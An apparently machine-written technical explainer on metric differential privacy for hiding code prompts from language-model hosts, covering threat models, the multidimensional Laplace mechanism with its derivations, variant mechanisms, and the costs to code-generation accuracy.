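# Metric differential privacy for prompts: how d_x-privacy hides text from model hosts, and what it costs in code generation

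## What a model host learns from a code prompt, and what metric differential privacy promises

Metric differential privacy (also written d_χ-privacy) is a mathematical limit on how much an observer can infer about a piece of data from a randomly altered copy of it. Computer scientists developed it in the early 2010s, partly to let people use location services without revealing exactly where they were, and later applied it to text. To protect a prompt, the client (the person or organisation sending it) adds random noise to it on their own machine, so the model host (the company running the language model) receives only the noisy version. The amount of noise depends on a parameter called ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε means more noise, which gives more privacy but usually worse answers. This tradeoff is hardest for code, because one wrong symbol can stop a program from running.

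### What the host receives

Here is an invented prompt from a developer at an insurance company:

> Write a Python function `first_repeat_claim(claims)` that returns the first policy number to appear twice in Project Heron's nightly feed. Skip anything in `HERON_EXEMPT`. It should pass this test: `assert first_repeat_claim([7012, 7055, 7055, 7090]) == 7055`

The task is a textbook exercise. *NOIR* (Nguyen, Ton and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same one, finding the first duplicate in a list, to illustrate what a host can see. The details around the task are the sensitive part. From them the host learns that the insurer screens for duplicate claims overnight, what the project's codename is, what a policy number looks like, and that some policies escape the screening. The host also has the finished program, since its own model wrote it. The program loops through the numbers, keeps a set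 of those it has met, and returns the first one it meets again.

Encrypting the connection does not change this, because the encryption ends at the host. Redaction helps, but it misses many of the secrets in code. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) built 1,300 synthetic prompts with labelled secrets, 300 of them snippets containing internal function names, database schemas, project codenames and credentials. Their redactor used pattern matching and a name-recognition model to find secrets and replace them with placeholders. On the code prompts, 42.8 percent of the labelled items still went out word for word, and 58.5 percent went out at least in part (a surviving run of four characters counted as partial). On prose full of personal details, 15.3 percent went out at least in part. Internal names such as `HERON_EXEMPT` are harder to detect than email addresses because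 they look like any other constant.

The usual assumption is that the host is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the agreed protocol and returns proper answers but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. In the version that Agyemang and colleagues use, the vendor logs requests, may keep them for training or debugging, and may receive a subpoena, but does not single out any particular client. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) adds that an honest host can suffer a break-in, so a client has reason to protect its data before sending it even if it trusts the host. Shared infrastructure can also leak prompts. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) cites an audit that found prompt caches shared between users at seven commercial providers, and an attack that used such sharing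 to reconstruct other people's prompts token by token.

Some leaks fall outside this threat model, and noise in the prompt won't stop them. The host still knows when requests come, how many there are and who pays for them. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude client employees who collude with the host. The editor itself may also send data through a channel that prompt protection doesn't cover. *Impossible to hide secret* (2026), which collects developers' complaints about AI coding editors, includes one user's forum post about an editor that contacted several outside domains at regular intervals even while idle.

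### Tokens and embeddings

A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols, so `first_repeat_claim` might become `first`, `_repeat` and `_claim`. Each token has a fixed number in the model's vocabulary, which the model uses to look up an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Training tends to put tokens with similar uses near each other. *dχ-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* (Asghar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that public collections of word embeddings typically use between 50 and 300 numbers per word, and that the straight-line distance between two points is a good measure of how related the two words are. Metric differential privacy relies on this distance.

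Sending embeddings instead of text doesn't hide the prompt if the model is open, because its embedding table is public and anyone can match a vector to its token. Sending the output of a later layer doesn't help much either. Nguyen and colleagues tested this without adding noise. They split an open model, CodeLlama-7B, so that the client ran the first attention block and the last four, and the host ran everything between. The host can still generate the program for itself without decoding the prompt, by passing the received vectors through its own layers and then through the public copy of the final layers.

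On MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems, the best reconstruction overlapped enough with the client's program to count as a leak about 99 percent of the time. That threshold is low and requires only that the reconstruction capture the gist. Under a stricter test, which required the reconstruction to pass at least one unit test that the original passed, about 46 percent still counted as leaks. Imported packages, function names or variable names appeared in 98 percent of reconstructions. Prompts were harder to recover. The attack succeeded on 96 percent of prompts without test cases but only about half of those with them, because the attack tools handled long mixtures of prose and code badly. Fine-tuning the client's layers and keeping them secret barely lowered the figures for code. Protection therefore requires making the vectors themselves ambiguous, which random noise does.

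### Local differential privacy

Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a token x and returns some output y, which could be another token or a noisy vector. M satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for every two inputs x and x′ and every output y,

$$\Pr[M(x)=y] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')=y].$$

The formula limits how much the host's beliefs can change. Suppose the host initially thinks the hidden token is equally likely to be `claim` or `refund`. After it observes y, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two probabilities above, which cannot exceed e^ε. At ε = 0, the host learns nothing from y. At ε = 2, y can shift the odds by a factor of at most about 7.4.

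"Local" means that the client adds the noise before anything leaves its machine. In the global version, a trusted curator holds everybody's raw data and adds noise only to what it publishes (Edemacu and Wu, 2024, *Privacy Preserving Prompt Engineering*). The global version is used to protect a model's training data. For example, *PrivCode* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) adds noise while fine-tuning a code model so that no single training snippet influences it much, and it treats the prompts as public. Training a model with differential privacy does not hide prompts from the host when the model is used.

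The local definition is hard to apply to text because it covers every two inputs. Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, point out that this forces every word to have a non-negligible chance of turning into any other word, however unrelated. The simplest local procedure, randomised response, reports the true word with some probability and otherwise picks another at random. With a vocabulary of 400,000 words and ε = 2, the true word can be at most 7.4 times as likely as any one alternative, so it comes out about once in 54,000 tries. Keeping the true word half the time would take an ε of about 13. The true word could then be over 400,000 times as likely as any one alternative, so the guarantee would be close to empty.

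*Differentially Private Natural Language Models* (Hu, Habernal and colleagues, 2023) makes the same criticism, using the example of a sentence about arriving at 2:00 pm. We might want to stop an observer from telling whether the time was 2:00 pm or 4:00 pm. Ordinary differential privacy also makes 2:00 pm hard to distinguish from 100:00 pm, which isn't useful because 100:00 pm isn't a real time.

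*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) gets around this by applying the local definition to single characters, where there are only a few dozen alternatives to spread the probability over. In tests on emails and clinical notes, language models restored ordinary words far more often than sensitive ones, which they recovered at about the rate of random strings. So local differential privacy may still be usable for text. Code looks like a worse fit, although those tests did not cover it. A model can repair a misspelt common word from context, but an internal identifier has no context outside the company, and the returned program needs to use it correctly.

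### Adding a distance

Most prompt-protection systems adopted a solution first developed for location data. *Broadening the Scope of Differential Privacy Using Metrics* (Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues, 2013) considers a person who does not mind an observer knowing that he is in Paris rather than New York, but does mind the observer knowing that he is at the Moulin Rouge rather than his office. Hiding which city he is in would require a lot of noise and benefit him little. The obvious solution is to make the strength of protection depend on how far apart the two places are.

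A companion paper, *Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012), applies this to a person in Paris searching for a nearby restaurant. Under the ordinary definition, any change of location, even to another continent, should have a negligible effect on what the phone sends, so the restaurant service would receive nothing useful. When the definition takes distance into account, the service cannot tell where in a neighbourhood the person is but can still tell Paris from London, which is enough to suggest somewhere to eat.

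Written for tokens, with d(x, x′) as the distance between two embeddings, metric differential privacy requires for every x, x′ and y that

$$\Pr[M(x)=y] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon\, d(x,x')}\,\Pr[M(x')=y].$$

Local differential privacy is the special case where d(x, x′) = 1 for every pair of different tokens, which reduces the exponent to ε, as in the earlier formula. `cost` and `while` are then equally far from `price`. Metric differential privacy replaces this uniform distance with one that reflects meaning. Feyisetan and colleagues applied the idea to words, using Euclidean distance between embeddings and Laplace noise adapted to that distance.

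This example uses ε = 2 and made-up distances of 0.5 between `price` and `cost` and 3 between `price` and `while`. The last column gives the highest confidence the host can reach about which word of a pair was the original, if it started at fifty-fifty.

| Pair | Distance | Largest odds factor | Host's belief, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| `price` / `cost`, metric | 0.5 | e^1 ≈ 2.7 | 73% |
| `price` / `while`, metric | 3 | e^6 ≈ 403 | 99.8% |
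| any two tokens, local | 1 | e^2 ≈ 7.4 | 88% |

The close pair gets better protection than local differential privacy would give at the same ε, while the distant pair gets almost none. These bounds are upper limits on how well the host can tell the tokens apart, and it may do worse. But the guarantee doesn't prevent the host from learning that the token was a word about money rather than a loop keyword.

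This trade-off works well for restaurant search, but less obviously for trade secrets. In the insurance prompt, a competitor would hardly care whether the developer wrote `claim` or `refund`, but would care that the company exempts certain policies from a fraud check. Metric differential privacy protects that kind of fact least, just as it protects a user's city less than their exact location.

The formula also makes ε a rate per unit of distance, so its value depends on the unit. In the location setting of Andrés and colleagues, ε = 0.1 per metre gives the same protection as ε = 100 per kilometre. Embedding spaces have arbitrary scales, so an ε chosen for one does not carry over to another.

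Metric differential privacy bounds what the host gains from the noisy output, but not how much the host can work out by combining that output with what it already knows. Andrés and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows that a user is at some airport, but not which one. Any noisy location accurate enough to be useful reveals the city, and therefore the airport. The host has a lot of similar prior knowledge about source code, because syntax and convention often leave only one sensible candidate for a gap. If a noisy token could be `return`, `returns` or `refund` and it stands at the start of the last line of a function, the host can easily infer that it is `return`.

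### Two properties that everything later relies on

The first is that post-processing does not weaken the guarantee. Any further computation on y that does not use x again satisfies the same bound, because the probability that a later step produces z is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs y that lead to z, and since each term obeys the inequality, so does the sum. A client can therefore round a noisy vector to the nearest real token, or ask a local model to fix the grammar of the noisy text. The host's attacks are also post-processing, so neither more computing power nor a better reconstruction model can push the odds past the bound.

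The condition about not going back to x matters when a client uses the original prompt to repair the returned program on its own machine. The repair is harmless as long as the result stays there, but putting the repaired program into the next prompt is a new release of private data, which the client must protect again.

The second property, composition, is that privacy losses add up. Feyisetan and colleagues prove it for a string of words. Their procedure treats each word independently, so the probability of a whole output is a product over positions, and the ratio for two strings is at most

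$$\prod_i e^{\varepsilon\, d(w_i, w'_i)} \;=\; e^{\varepsilon \sum_i d(w_i, w'_i)}.$$

For a whole prompt, the exponent is ε times the sum of the token distances. Some authors, including Asghar and colleagues, instead give m words a privacy parameter of mε. If no position differs by more than a distance d, the sum is at most m·d, so the two statements agree.

The size of the sum depends on what the client wants to hide. At ε = 2, if two prompts differ in a single token at distance 0.5, the bound is a factor of 2.7, however long the prompts are. If they differ in twenty tokens, each at distance 0.5, the bound is e^20, or about 485 million. The guarantee then limits what the host can infer about any one word, but puts almost no limit on what it can infer about the overall request.

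Code makes this worse because it repeats names. If a variable occurs ten times in a pasted function, the host receives ten independently noised copies of its name. Renaming the variable changes all ten positions, so even a rename to a token only 0.5 away has a summed distance of 5 and a factor of e^10, roughly 22,000.

Repetition across messages has the same effect. Anshumaan and colleagues measured this on medical values rather than code. When an attacker got fresh noise on each request for the same value, its average reconstruction error fell from 21.8 percent with one request to 6.2 percent with sixteen. Their remedy is to add noise once, store the result and compute everything else from the stored copy, which causes no further privacy loss because of the post-processing property. A coding agent that sends the same file on every turn with new noise each time is exposed to the same attack.

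### What counts as a good answer

A client could keep its prompt private by sending random tokens, so a privacy method must also be judged by whether the generated code still works. A unit test checks this by running the program on a given input and comparing the result with the expected one, as the `assert` line in the insurance prompt does. Pass@1 is the share of programming problems for which a single generated program passes all the tests.

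Noise usually does less damage to text tasks than to code generation. Feyisetan and colleagues report a loss of under 2 percent when they trained binary classifiers on noisy text. A film review is still positive if noise changes "great" to "excellent", which helps explain the small loss. Generation is harder than classification because the model writes one token at a time and each mistake affects the tokens after it. Code must also follow strict syntax. Liu and colleagues, who encountered the problem in training, note that noise can break paired structures such as if-else blocks or damage key identifiers, leaving a program that does not compile.

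BLEU, a metric borrowed from translation, scores the overlap of words between two texts. Nguyen and colleagues point out that changing one token can make a program fail every test while hardly changing its BLEU score. A method can therefore look nearly lossless by BLEU and still produce unusable programs.

Pass@1 is also only as strict as the tests behind it. Suppose noise turns `first` into `last` in the insurance prompt, a plausible swap because the two words are probably close together in most embeddings. The model will return a function that finds the last number to repeat instead of the first. The developer's one test will not catch the error, because 7055 is both the first and the last number to repeat in that list.

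## Replacing words by adding Laplace noise to their embeddings

The standard method for applying metric differential privacy to text can produce swaps such as `last` for `first`. It goes through the text one word at a time, adds random noise to each word's embedding, and outputs the word whose embedding is nearest to the result. It is usually called the multidimensional Laplace mechanism, though some papers call it Madlib. Since the output is ordinary text, a client can send it to any hosted model without the host changing anything.

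The noise comes from location privacy, where Andrés and colleagues worked out how to sample it efficiently for points on a map. Fernandes, Dras and McIver (2018), in *Generalised Differential Privacy for Text Document Processing*, extended the method to any number of dimensions to disguise who wrote a document. They replaced words in fan fiction stories, aiming to keep the topic recognisable while obscuring the author's style. They also noticed that the topic sometimes identifies the author, as when a first-hand account of breaking the free-fall record can only have come from one person. A code prompt that describes a company's unusual process can identify the company in the same way. Feyisetan and colleagues then turned the method into a word-by-word filter for text, and most later work builds on their version.

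### How the mechanism works

Write φ(w) for the embedding of a word w, and n for the number of dimensions. For each word, the client does the following:

1. Look up φ(w) in a public embedding table.
2. Draw a random direction. To do this, draw n numbers independently from the standard normal distribution, treat them as a vector, and divide it by its own length. The result is a vector u of length 1.
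3. Draw a length r from a Gamma distribution with shape n and rate ε.
4. Add the noise, which gives the point φ(w) + r·u.
5. Find the word in the vocabulary whose embedding is closest to that point, and output it.

The normal distribution in step 2 makes every direction equally likely, because the probability density of a vector of independent normal numbers depends only on its length. Drawing each coordinate uniformly between −1 and 1 would make directions towards the corners of a cube more likely.

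The original word is in the vocabulary, so step 5 may return it unchanged. The client can't directly add noise to an internal name like `HERON_EXEMPT`, because the table of word embeddings has no entry for it. The client has to split the name into pieces that the table contains, or handle it some other way.

### Why the length follows a Gamma distribution

The mechanism needs noise whose density at a point z is

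$$p(z) = c\,e^{-\varepsilon \|z\|},$$

where ‖z‖ is the length of z and c is a constant that makes the total probability 1 (in two dimensions, c = ε²/2π). Each extra unit of distance then makes a given point less likely by the same factor, e^ε.

It would be natural to assume that the length therefore follows an exponential distribution, but there are more points at longer distances. In two dimensions, a circle of radius 2 has twice the circumference of a circle of radius 1. In n dimensions, the surface of a sphere grows in proportion to r^(n−1). The probability of a length r is the density at that distance multiplied by the amount of space there, so it is proportional to r^(n−1)·e^(−εr). After scaling to a total of 1, this is the Gamma distribution:

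$$f(r) = \frac{\varepsilon^n}{(n-1)!}\, r^{n-1} e^{-\varepsilon r}.$$

The average length follows from the standard integral of r^n·e^(−εr), which equals n!/ε^(n+1):

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{\varepsilon^n}{(n-1)!}\int_0^\infty r^{n} e^{-\varepsilon r}\,dr = \frac{\varepsilon^n}{(n-1)!}\cdot\frac{n!}{\varepsilon^{n+1}} = \frac{n}{\varepsilon}.$$

In n dimensions, the length of the noise vector has a standard deviation of √n/ε. At ε = 10, the average length is 0.2 in two dimensions and 30 in 300 dimensions, where the standard deviation is only about 1.7. Almost every draw in 300 dimensions therefore has a length close to 30, even though the density is highest at zero. Because the same ε adds 150 times as much noise in 300 dimensions as in two, papers that use 300-dimensional embeddings report values of ε that would look recklessly large in ordinary differential privacy.

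Drawing the length r of the noise vector from an exponential distribution would break the guarantee. The noise density in n dimensions would then contain an extra factor of 1/r^(n−1), which is infinite at the token's own embedding, so a noisy vector very close to one embedding would nearly reveal the token. Adding one-dimensional Laplace noise to each coordinate gives a guarantee in terms of the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences along each coordinate. In 300 dimensions this can be up to 17 times the straight-line distance, so the same ε would give a much weaker guarantee.

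### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose the noisy vector lands at a point v. If the original token was w, the density at v is c·e^(−ε‖v−φ(w)‖), and if it was w′ the density is c·e^(−ε‖v−φ(w′)‖). The constant is the same in both, because the noise has the same shape wherever it starts. The ratio of the two densities is

$$\frac{p(v \mid w)}{p(v \mid w')} = e^{\varepsilon\left(\|v-\phi(w')\| - \|v-\phi(w)\|\right)} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon\,\|\phi(w)-\phi(w')\|}.$$

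By the triangle inequality, the distance from v to φ(w′) is at most the distance from v to φ(w) plus the distance from φ(w) to φ(w′). The distances from v to the two embeddings therefore differ by at most the distance between the embeddings, which is the bound that metric differential privacy requires.

The search for the nearest word is post-processing, so the same bound covers the word that the client outputs.

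The bound is exact when v lies on the line through both embeddings, beyond φ(w) as seen from φ(w′), because the two distances then differ by exactly the distance between the tokens. In those cases, a host that received the raw vector v could learn as much as the guarantee allows. Rounding to the nearest word discards some of that information, but the proof does not use this to tighten the bound.

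The proof also assumes that the embedding table does not depend on the private text. If a company had trained the table on its own confidential code, the search in step 5 would use private data, and the proof would not cover any resulting leak.

### An example with four tokens

In an example with made-up coordinates, a vocabulary has four tokens embedded in two dimensions. With ε = 2, the noise has an average length of 1. The client wants to hide `sort`, whose embedding is (2.0, 2.0).

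In one run, the two normal draws are −0.9 and 1.2. They form a vector of length 1.5, so the direction of the noise is (−0.6, 0.8). The Gamma draw gives a length of 0.4, so the noise is (−0.24, 0.32) and the noisy point is (1.76, 2.32). In another run, the normal draws are 1.6 and 1.2, so the direction is (0.8, 0.6), and the Gamma draw is 1.1. The noise is then (0.88, 0.66) and the noisy point is (2.88, 2.66).

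| Token | Coordinates | Distance from `sort` | Distance from (1.76, 2.32) | Distance from (2.88, 2.66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sort` | (2.0, 2.0) | 0 | **0.40** | 1.10 |
| `sorted` | (2.6, 2.8) | 1.00 | 0.97 | **0.31** |
| `filter` | (4.0, 1.0) | 2.24 | 2.60 | 2.00 |
| `delete` | (0.0, −1.0) | 3.61 | 3.76 | 4.66 |

The client outputs `sort` in the run with the short noise vector and `sorted` in the run with the long one. The direction of the noise matters as well as its length. A noise vector of length 1.1 in the opposite direction would have landed at (1.12, 1.34), where `sort` is still the nearest token. According to Asghar and colleagues, the original token is kept exactly when, for every other token, the noise moves the point less than half of the way towards it. Half of the distance to `sorted` is 0.5. The short vector moved the point 0.11 in that direction, and the long one moved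 it 1.06. With these coordinates, about 24 percent of all noise draws end up closer to `sorted` than to `sort`.

If the host sees `sorted`, its odds that the original word was `sort` rather than `sorted` can shift by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. For `sort` versus `delete`, the factor is at most about 1,350.

Even this mild replacement can break a program. Python lists have a `sort` method, but `sorted` is a separate built-in function, so `claims.sorted()` raises an error. The same swap would be harmless in the English part of a prompt, because a model will interpret "sorted the claims" as a request to sort them.

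### The original experiments

Feyisetan and colleagues assume a trusted curator who collects words from many users and passes them to an analyst, rather than a client and a model host. The noise is meant to stop the analyst from recognising people by their choice of words. Their experiments therefore measure how well a model can learn from noisy text or classify it, not how well it can answer a noisy request.

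They used GloVe, a public set of word embeddings, in 300 dimensions, and trained bidirectional LSTMs, a type of neural network that was standard for text before transformers. The models labeled IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, classified the emails of ten Enron authors, and matched questions about insurance with their answers. In one version they trained on noisy text and tested on plain text, and in the other they did the reverse.

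The reported loss of under 2 percent comes from the film review classifier, which performed well in both versions. Performance fell on the other two tasks, and question answering was the most sensitive to noise. The insurance questions averaged about seven words, against 42 words per sentence in the reviews, which may explain part of the difference. If noise ruins one word of a long review, the other words still show whether the reviewer liked the film, but a seven-word question, like a coding prompt, may depend on every word.

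The privacy test used an auditing tool that tries to detect whether a given user's web searches were in a model's training data. The tool's performance was measured by AUC, where 1.0 means perfect discrimination and 0.5 means guessing. It scored 1.0 against two older methods of scrambling search queries. Against the Laplace mechanism it scored 0.36 at ε = 23, 0.61 at ε = 29, 0.85 at ε = 35 and 0.98 at ε = 52. By the n/ε formula, the average noise length was about 13 at ε = 23 and a little under 6 at ε = 52.

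At the smallest values of ε the scores were far below 0.5, with a low of 0.04 at ε = 12. Feyisetan and colleagues count this as better than chance for privacy, but an attacker who noticed that the tool was wrong almost every time could reverse its answers. The steady rise above ε = 23 is easier to interpret. The test measures how well an attacker can recognise users in training data, not how much of a single text a host could reconstruct.

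Their sample replacements show what a host would see. At a setting where words came back unchanged about 50 times in 1,000, replacements for "encryption" included "freebsd", "multibody", "56-bit" and "public-key". At a setting where words came back unchanged about 300 times in 1,000, they included "decryption", "encrypt" and "encrypted". The second set works well for keeping a document on the same topic, but in a request for code, replacing "encryption" with "decryption" changes the request to the opposite function.

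### Changing the shape of the noise

The Laplace mechanism draws the noise for every word from the same distribution, although words are unevenly spread through the embedding space. According to *Guiding Text-to-Text Privatization by Syntax* (Arnold, Yesilbas and Weinzierl, 2023), the noise is too large in crowded areas for the mechanism to select a relevant neighbour from the many irrelevant ones. In sparse areas the noise is too small, so the nearest word to the noisy point is usually the original.

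**Isolated words.** *A Differentially Private Text Perturbation Method Using a Regularized Mahalanobis Metric* (Xu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) addresses the sparse areas by stretching the noise from a sphere into an ellipse. The noise reaches further in the directions in which the vocabulary is most spread out, so an isolated word has a better chance of being replaced by a neighbour. The client draws a direction and a Gamma-distributed length as before, then multiplies the noise vector by the square root of λΣ + (1−λ)I. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the vocabulary's embeddings, scaled to keep the overall amount of noise the same, and I is the identity matrix. Setting λ = 0 gives the Laplace mechanism, and λ = 1 stretches the noise fully.

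Isolated words matter for privacy because they are often rare. In the two datasets that Xu and colleagues used, disaster-related tweets and text messages, each of the 50 most isolated words appeared on average in only 0.1 to 0.4 percent of the messages, so one such word could identify a particular message. An unusual codename could similarly identify a company.

The stretching made words much less likely to come back unchanged. At ε = 10, with 300-dimensional embeddings, the average word came back unchanged 69 times out of 100 under the Laplace mechanism and 30 times under full stretching. At ε = 20, it did so 95 and 66 times. Accuracy at detecting disaster tweets and spam was about the same for both, but these tasks tolerate changed words well. The two mechanisms also measure distance differently. In directions where the ellipse is narrower than the sphere, two tokens count as further apart,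 so the bound on telling them apart is looser at the same ε. Xu and colleagues prove limits on how much the two guarantees can differ, but those limits can be far apart.

**Crowded and sparse regions.** Carvalho, Vasiloudis and Feyisetan (2021), in *TEM*, drop the noise vector altogether. Their truncated exponential mechanism treats the problem as a choice from a list, in which each word y has a probability that falls with its distance from the original word w:

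$$\Pr[M(w)=y] = \frac{e^{-\varepsilon d(w,y)/2}}{\sum_{u} e^{-\varepsilon d(w,u)/2}}.$$

The probabilities depend on which words surround w, so the mechanism adapts to how crowded the region is. This adaptation makes the factor of one half necessary. With Laplace noise, the constant c is the same for every token and cancels out of the ratio. Here the sum in the denominator changes from one word to the next by a factor of up to e^(εd/2), and the numerator changes by up to the same factor, so the ratio can be as large as e^(εd), the maximum allowed.

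For the four tokens above at ε = 2, the formula gives `sort` a 67 percent chance of staying the same, a 25 percent chance of becoming `sorted`, 7 percent for `filter` and 2 percent for `delete`. `delete`, which is far from the other three, would stay the same about 95 percent of the time, so this formula does not protect isolated words in a small vocabulary. In a real vocabulary, hundreds of thousands of distant words each add a little to the sum, which makes a change more likely.

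Working through such a vocabulary for every word would be slow, so the mechanism treats all words beyond a threshold distance γ as if they were exactly γ away. It combines them into a single entry, weighted by how many there are, and if that entry wins, it picks one of them at random. To make the choice, it adds random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the scores and takes the highest, which produces the same probabilities as the formula. Carvalho and colleagues also give a rule for the threshold. If

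$$\gamma \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{(1-\beta)(|W|-1)}{\beta},$$

where |W| is the size of the vocabulary, the output lies within γ of the original word with probability at least 1 − β. For 400,000 words and β = 0.001, this gives a threshold of about 19.8 at ε = 2 and about 4 at ε = 10. The rule does not look at the private text, so using it costs no privacy.

They compared the two mechanisms by training a sentiment classifier on noisy IMDb reviews. At ε = 2 the classifier reached 75 percent accuracy with the truncated mechanism and 52 percent with Laplace noise, where guessing between the two classes would give about 50 percent. An attack that tried to identify the training reviews did no better than guessing against either mechanism. But from about ε = 4 upwards, they describe the formal privacy of their own mechanism as insignificant, while the Laplace version still resisted the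 attack to some extent because it adds more noise than its guarantee requires. Part of the gain in accuracy at a given ε therefore comes from giving up protection that the Laplace mechanism provides beyond its formal guarantee.

The shift from changing almost every word to changing almost none can also be abrupt. In the IMDb tests in *A Comparative Analysis of Word-Level Metric Differential Privacy* (2024), the truncated mechanism left almost no words unchanged at the strictest setting, between 68 and 99 percent in the middle of the range, and 99.9 percent at the loosest. In high dimensions, the Laplace mechanism tends to return either the same word or an unrelated one, and Asghar and colleagues doubt that the stretched noise or the truncated choice fixes this.

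**Unrelated replacements.** Feyisetan, Diethe and Drake (2019), in *Leveraging Hierarchical Representations for Preserving Privacy and Utility in Text*, tried to make the replacements more general instead of merely different, so that "London" might become "England" or "city". They replaced ordinary space with hyperbolic space, which suits hierarchies because it has much more room towards its edge. In their version every word is a point inside a ball of radius 1, with general concepts near the centre and specific ones near the boundary, and the distance between two points is

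$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(1 + \frac{2\|u-v\|^2}{(1-\|u\|^2)(1-\|v\|^2)}\right).$$

Two points with a Euclidean distance of 0.1 are about 0.2 apart in hyperbolic distance if one is at the centre, but about 1.15 apart if they lie on the same radius, at 0.85 and 0.95. Sampling the noise is harder here, so they used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that gradually converges to the right distribution. They trained 100-dimensional embeddings on about 126,000 "is a" relations taken from web pages.

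To compare this with Laplace noise, they matched the two so that the word most likely to come back unchanged did so equally often under both. At a hyperbolic ε of 1, the average word then came back unchanged about 2 times in 1,000, compared with roughly 50 for Laplace noise. Carvalho and colleagues object that the share of unchanged words is not a fair way to compare mechanisms that use different distances. A film review classifier was 58.4 percent accurate at ε = 0.125, almost the same as when they substituted words at random, and 74.5 percent accurate at ε = 8. It reached about 80 percent on the original text. The approach suits requests such as a weather query, where the state can replace the city. Code offers few such generalisations, since a program cannot call "an operation" in place of `sort`.

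All the versions that search an embedding table need that table and an index for finding neighbours on the client's machine. Together these can take up several gigabytes, which matters more for a phone than for a company's server. *BRR* (Carvalho, Vasiloudis and Feyisetan, 2021) shrinks the table by converting each embedding into 256 bits. To replace a word, it flips each of the word's bits with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) and looks up the nearest word, which gives a privacy guarantee that depends on the number of bits in which two words differ. After ε was converted between the two distances, accuracy on film reviews was similar to that of the Laplace mechanism at small ε and better at larger ε.

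None of these changes accounts for a word's part of speech. Arnold and colleagues ran the Laplace mechanism on a vocabulary of about 24,500 words and found that replacements were more often nouns as the noise grew. At ε = 10, only 45.1 percent of replacements kept the original word's part of speech, and in one sentence "before" became "1979". They then took the 20 words nearest to the noisy point and chose the closest one with the same part of speech as the original. This raised the share of matches to 81.4 percent and improved accuracy on later tasks by up to 4.66 percent.

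A similar filter for code could replace keywords only with keywords and names only with names, which would prevent many syntax errors. But the filter uses the original word again after adding the noise, so it is not post-processing and the proof above does not cover it. A name in the output would suggest that the input was a name, whatever the value of ε. The client would have to treat the category as public. This may be a small loss in code, because the surrounding syntax usually reveals the category.

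## Why the noise usually returns the same word or an unrelated one

In the four-token example, a short noise vector left `sort` unchanged and a longer one turned it into `sorted`. Asghar and colleagues found that the Laplace mechanism rarely produces such related words with real embeddings. As ε rises and the noise shrinks, the output goes almost directly from unrelated words to the original word, when it should pass through related words in between.

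They drew 5,000 words at random and ran them through the mechanism at many values of ε, using public 300-dimensional embeddings, including GloVe-Wiki (400,000 words) and Word2Vec (3 million words). They sorted each output into one of three groups: the original word, one of its 100 nearest neighbours, or anything else. The mechanism almost never returned one of the 100 neighbours. As ε rose, the output shifted from mostly unrelated words to mostly the original word, between about ε = 10 and ε = 20 on GloVe-Wiki and between about 50 and 60 on Word2Vec.

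With ordinary numbers, the noise can return mostly close neighbours. Asghar and colleagues added one-dimensional Laplace noise to the number 400,000, rounded the result to the nearest integer, and counted any other integer within 100 as a close neighbour. Distant integers dominated at ε = 0.001, but close neighbours soon replaced them as ε rose, and above ε = 1 nearly every output was the original number or a close neighbour. By the Laplace formula, about 97 percent of outputs are close neighbours at ε = 0.05, whereas no value of ε makes them this common in the 300-dimensional version.

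They also sanitised a short clinic note, this time with 100-dimensional GloVe embeddings at ε = 10. The original starts "Maria Gonzalez, a patient at Riverside Clinic, was diagnosed with depression". The sanitised version starts "maria carvalho, full patient raised bottomland clinic, was diagnosed with evanston". Of the note's 35 words, 15 came back unchanged, including "prescribed", "medication" and "therapy", while "and" became "deadlock" and "weekly" became "quiz". A few words were replaced by close neighbours, with Oak Drive becoming Poplar Drive and 2023 becoming 2028.

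When they asked ChatGPT to correct the grammar, it produced a fluent note about a patient diagnosed *in* Evanston. The note no longer mentions depression, but a reader still learns that someone called Maria takes medication and has therapy. ChatGPT also added "cognitive therapy", which was in neither version.

### How far the noise moves a word towards its neighbours

At ε = 10 in 300 dimensions, the mechanism can return the original word even though the noise vector is about 30 units long and the average GloVe-Wiki word is only about 5.8 units from its nearest neighbour. Only the part of the noise that points towards a neighbour can move the word closer to that neighbour than to its original position, and in 300 dimensions that part is small.

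Call this part Z. It equals r·cos θ, where r is the length of the noise and θ is the angle between the noise and the direction of the neighbour. Its average is 0, because every direction is as likely as its opposite. To find its spread, rotate the axes so that the first one points at the neighbour. Then cos θ is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/n. The average of r² for the Gamma distribution is its variance plus its squared mean, n/ε² + n²/ε². Length and direction are independent, so

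$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathbb{E}[r^2]\;\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta] = \frac{n^2+n}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{1}{n} = \frac{n+1}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The standard deviation is therefore √(n+1)/ε, or √301/10 ≈ 1.735 here. A noise vector 30 units long typically moves the word less than 2 units towards any particular neighbour.

The original word w stays closer to the noisy point than its nearest neighbour x₁ as long as Z is less than half the distance between them. For x₁ to beat the second-nearest neighbour x₂, the projection of the noise on the line from x₁ to x₂ must satisfy

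$$Z < \frac{\|w-x_2\|^2-\|w-x_1\|^2}{2\,\|x_1-x_2\|}.$$

If the two neighbours are equally far from w, the right-hand side is 0 and each has an even chance. Asghar and colleagues averaged both thresholds over 5,000 words. On 300-dimensional GloVe-Wiki, the averages are 2.896 for the original word and 0.282 for the first neighbour.

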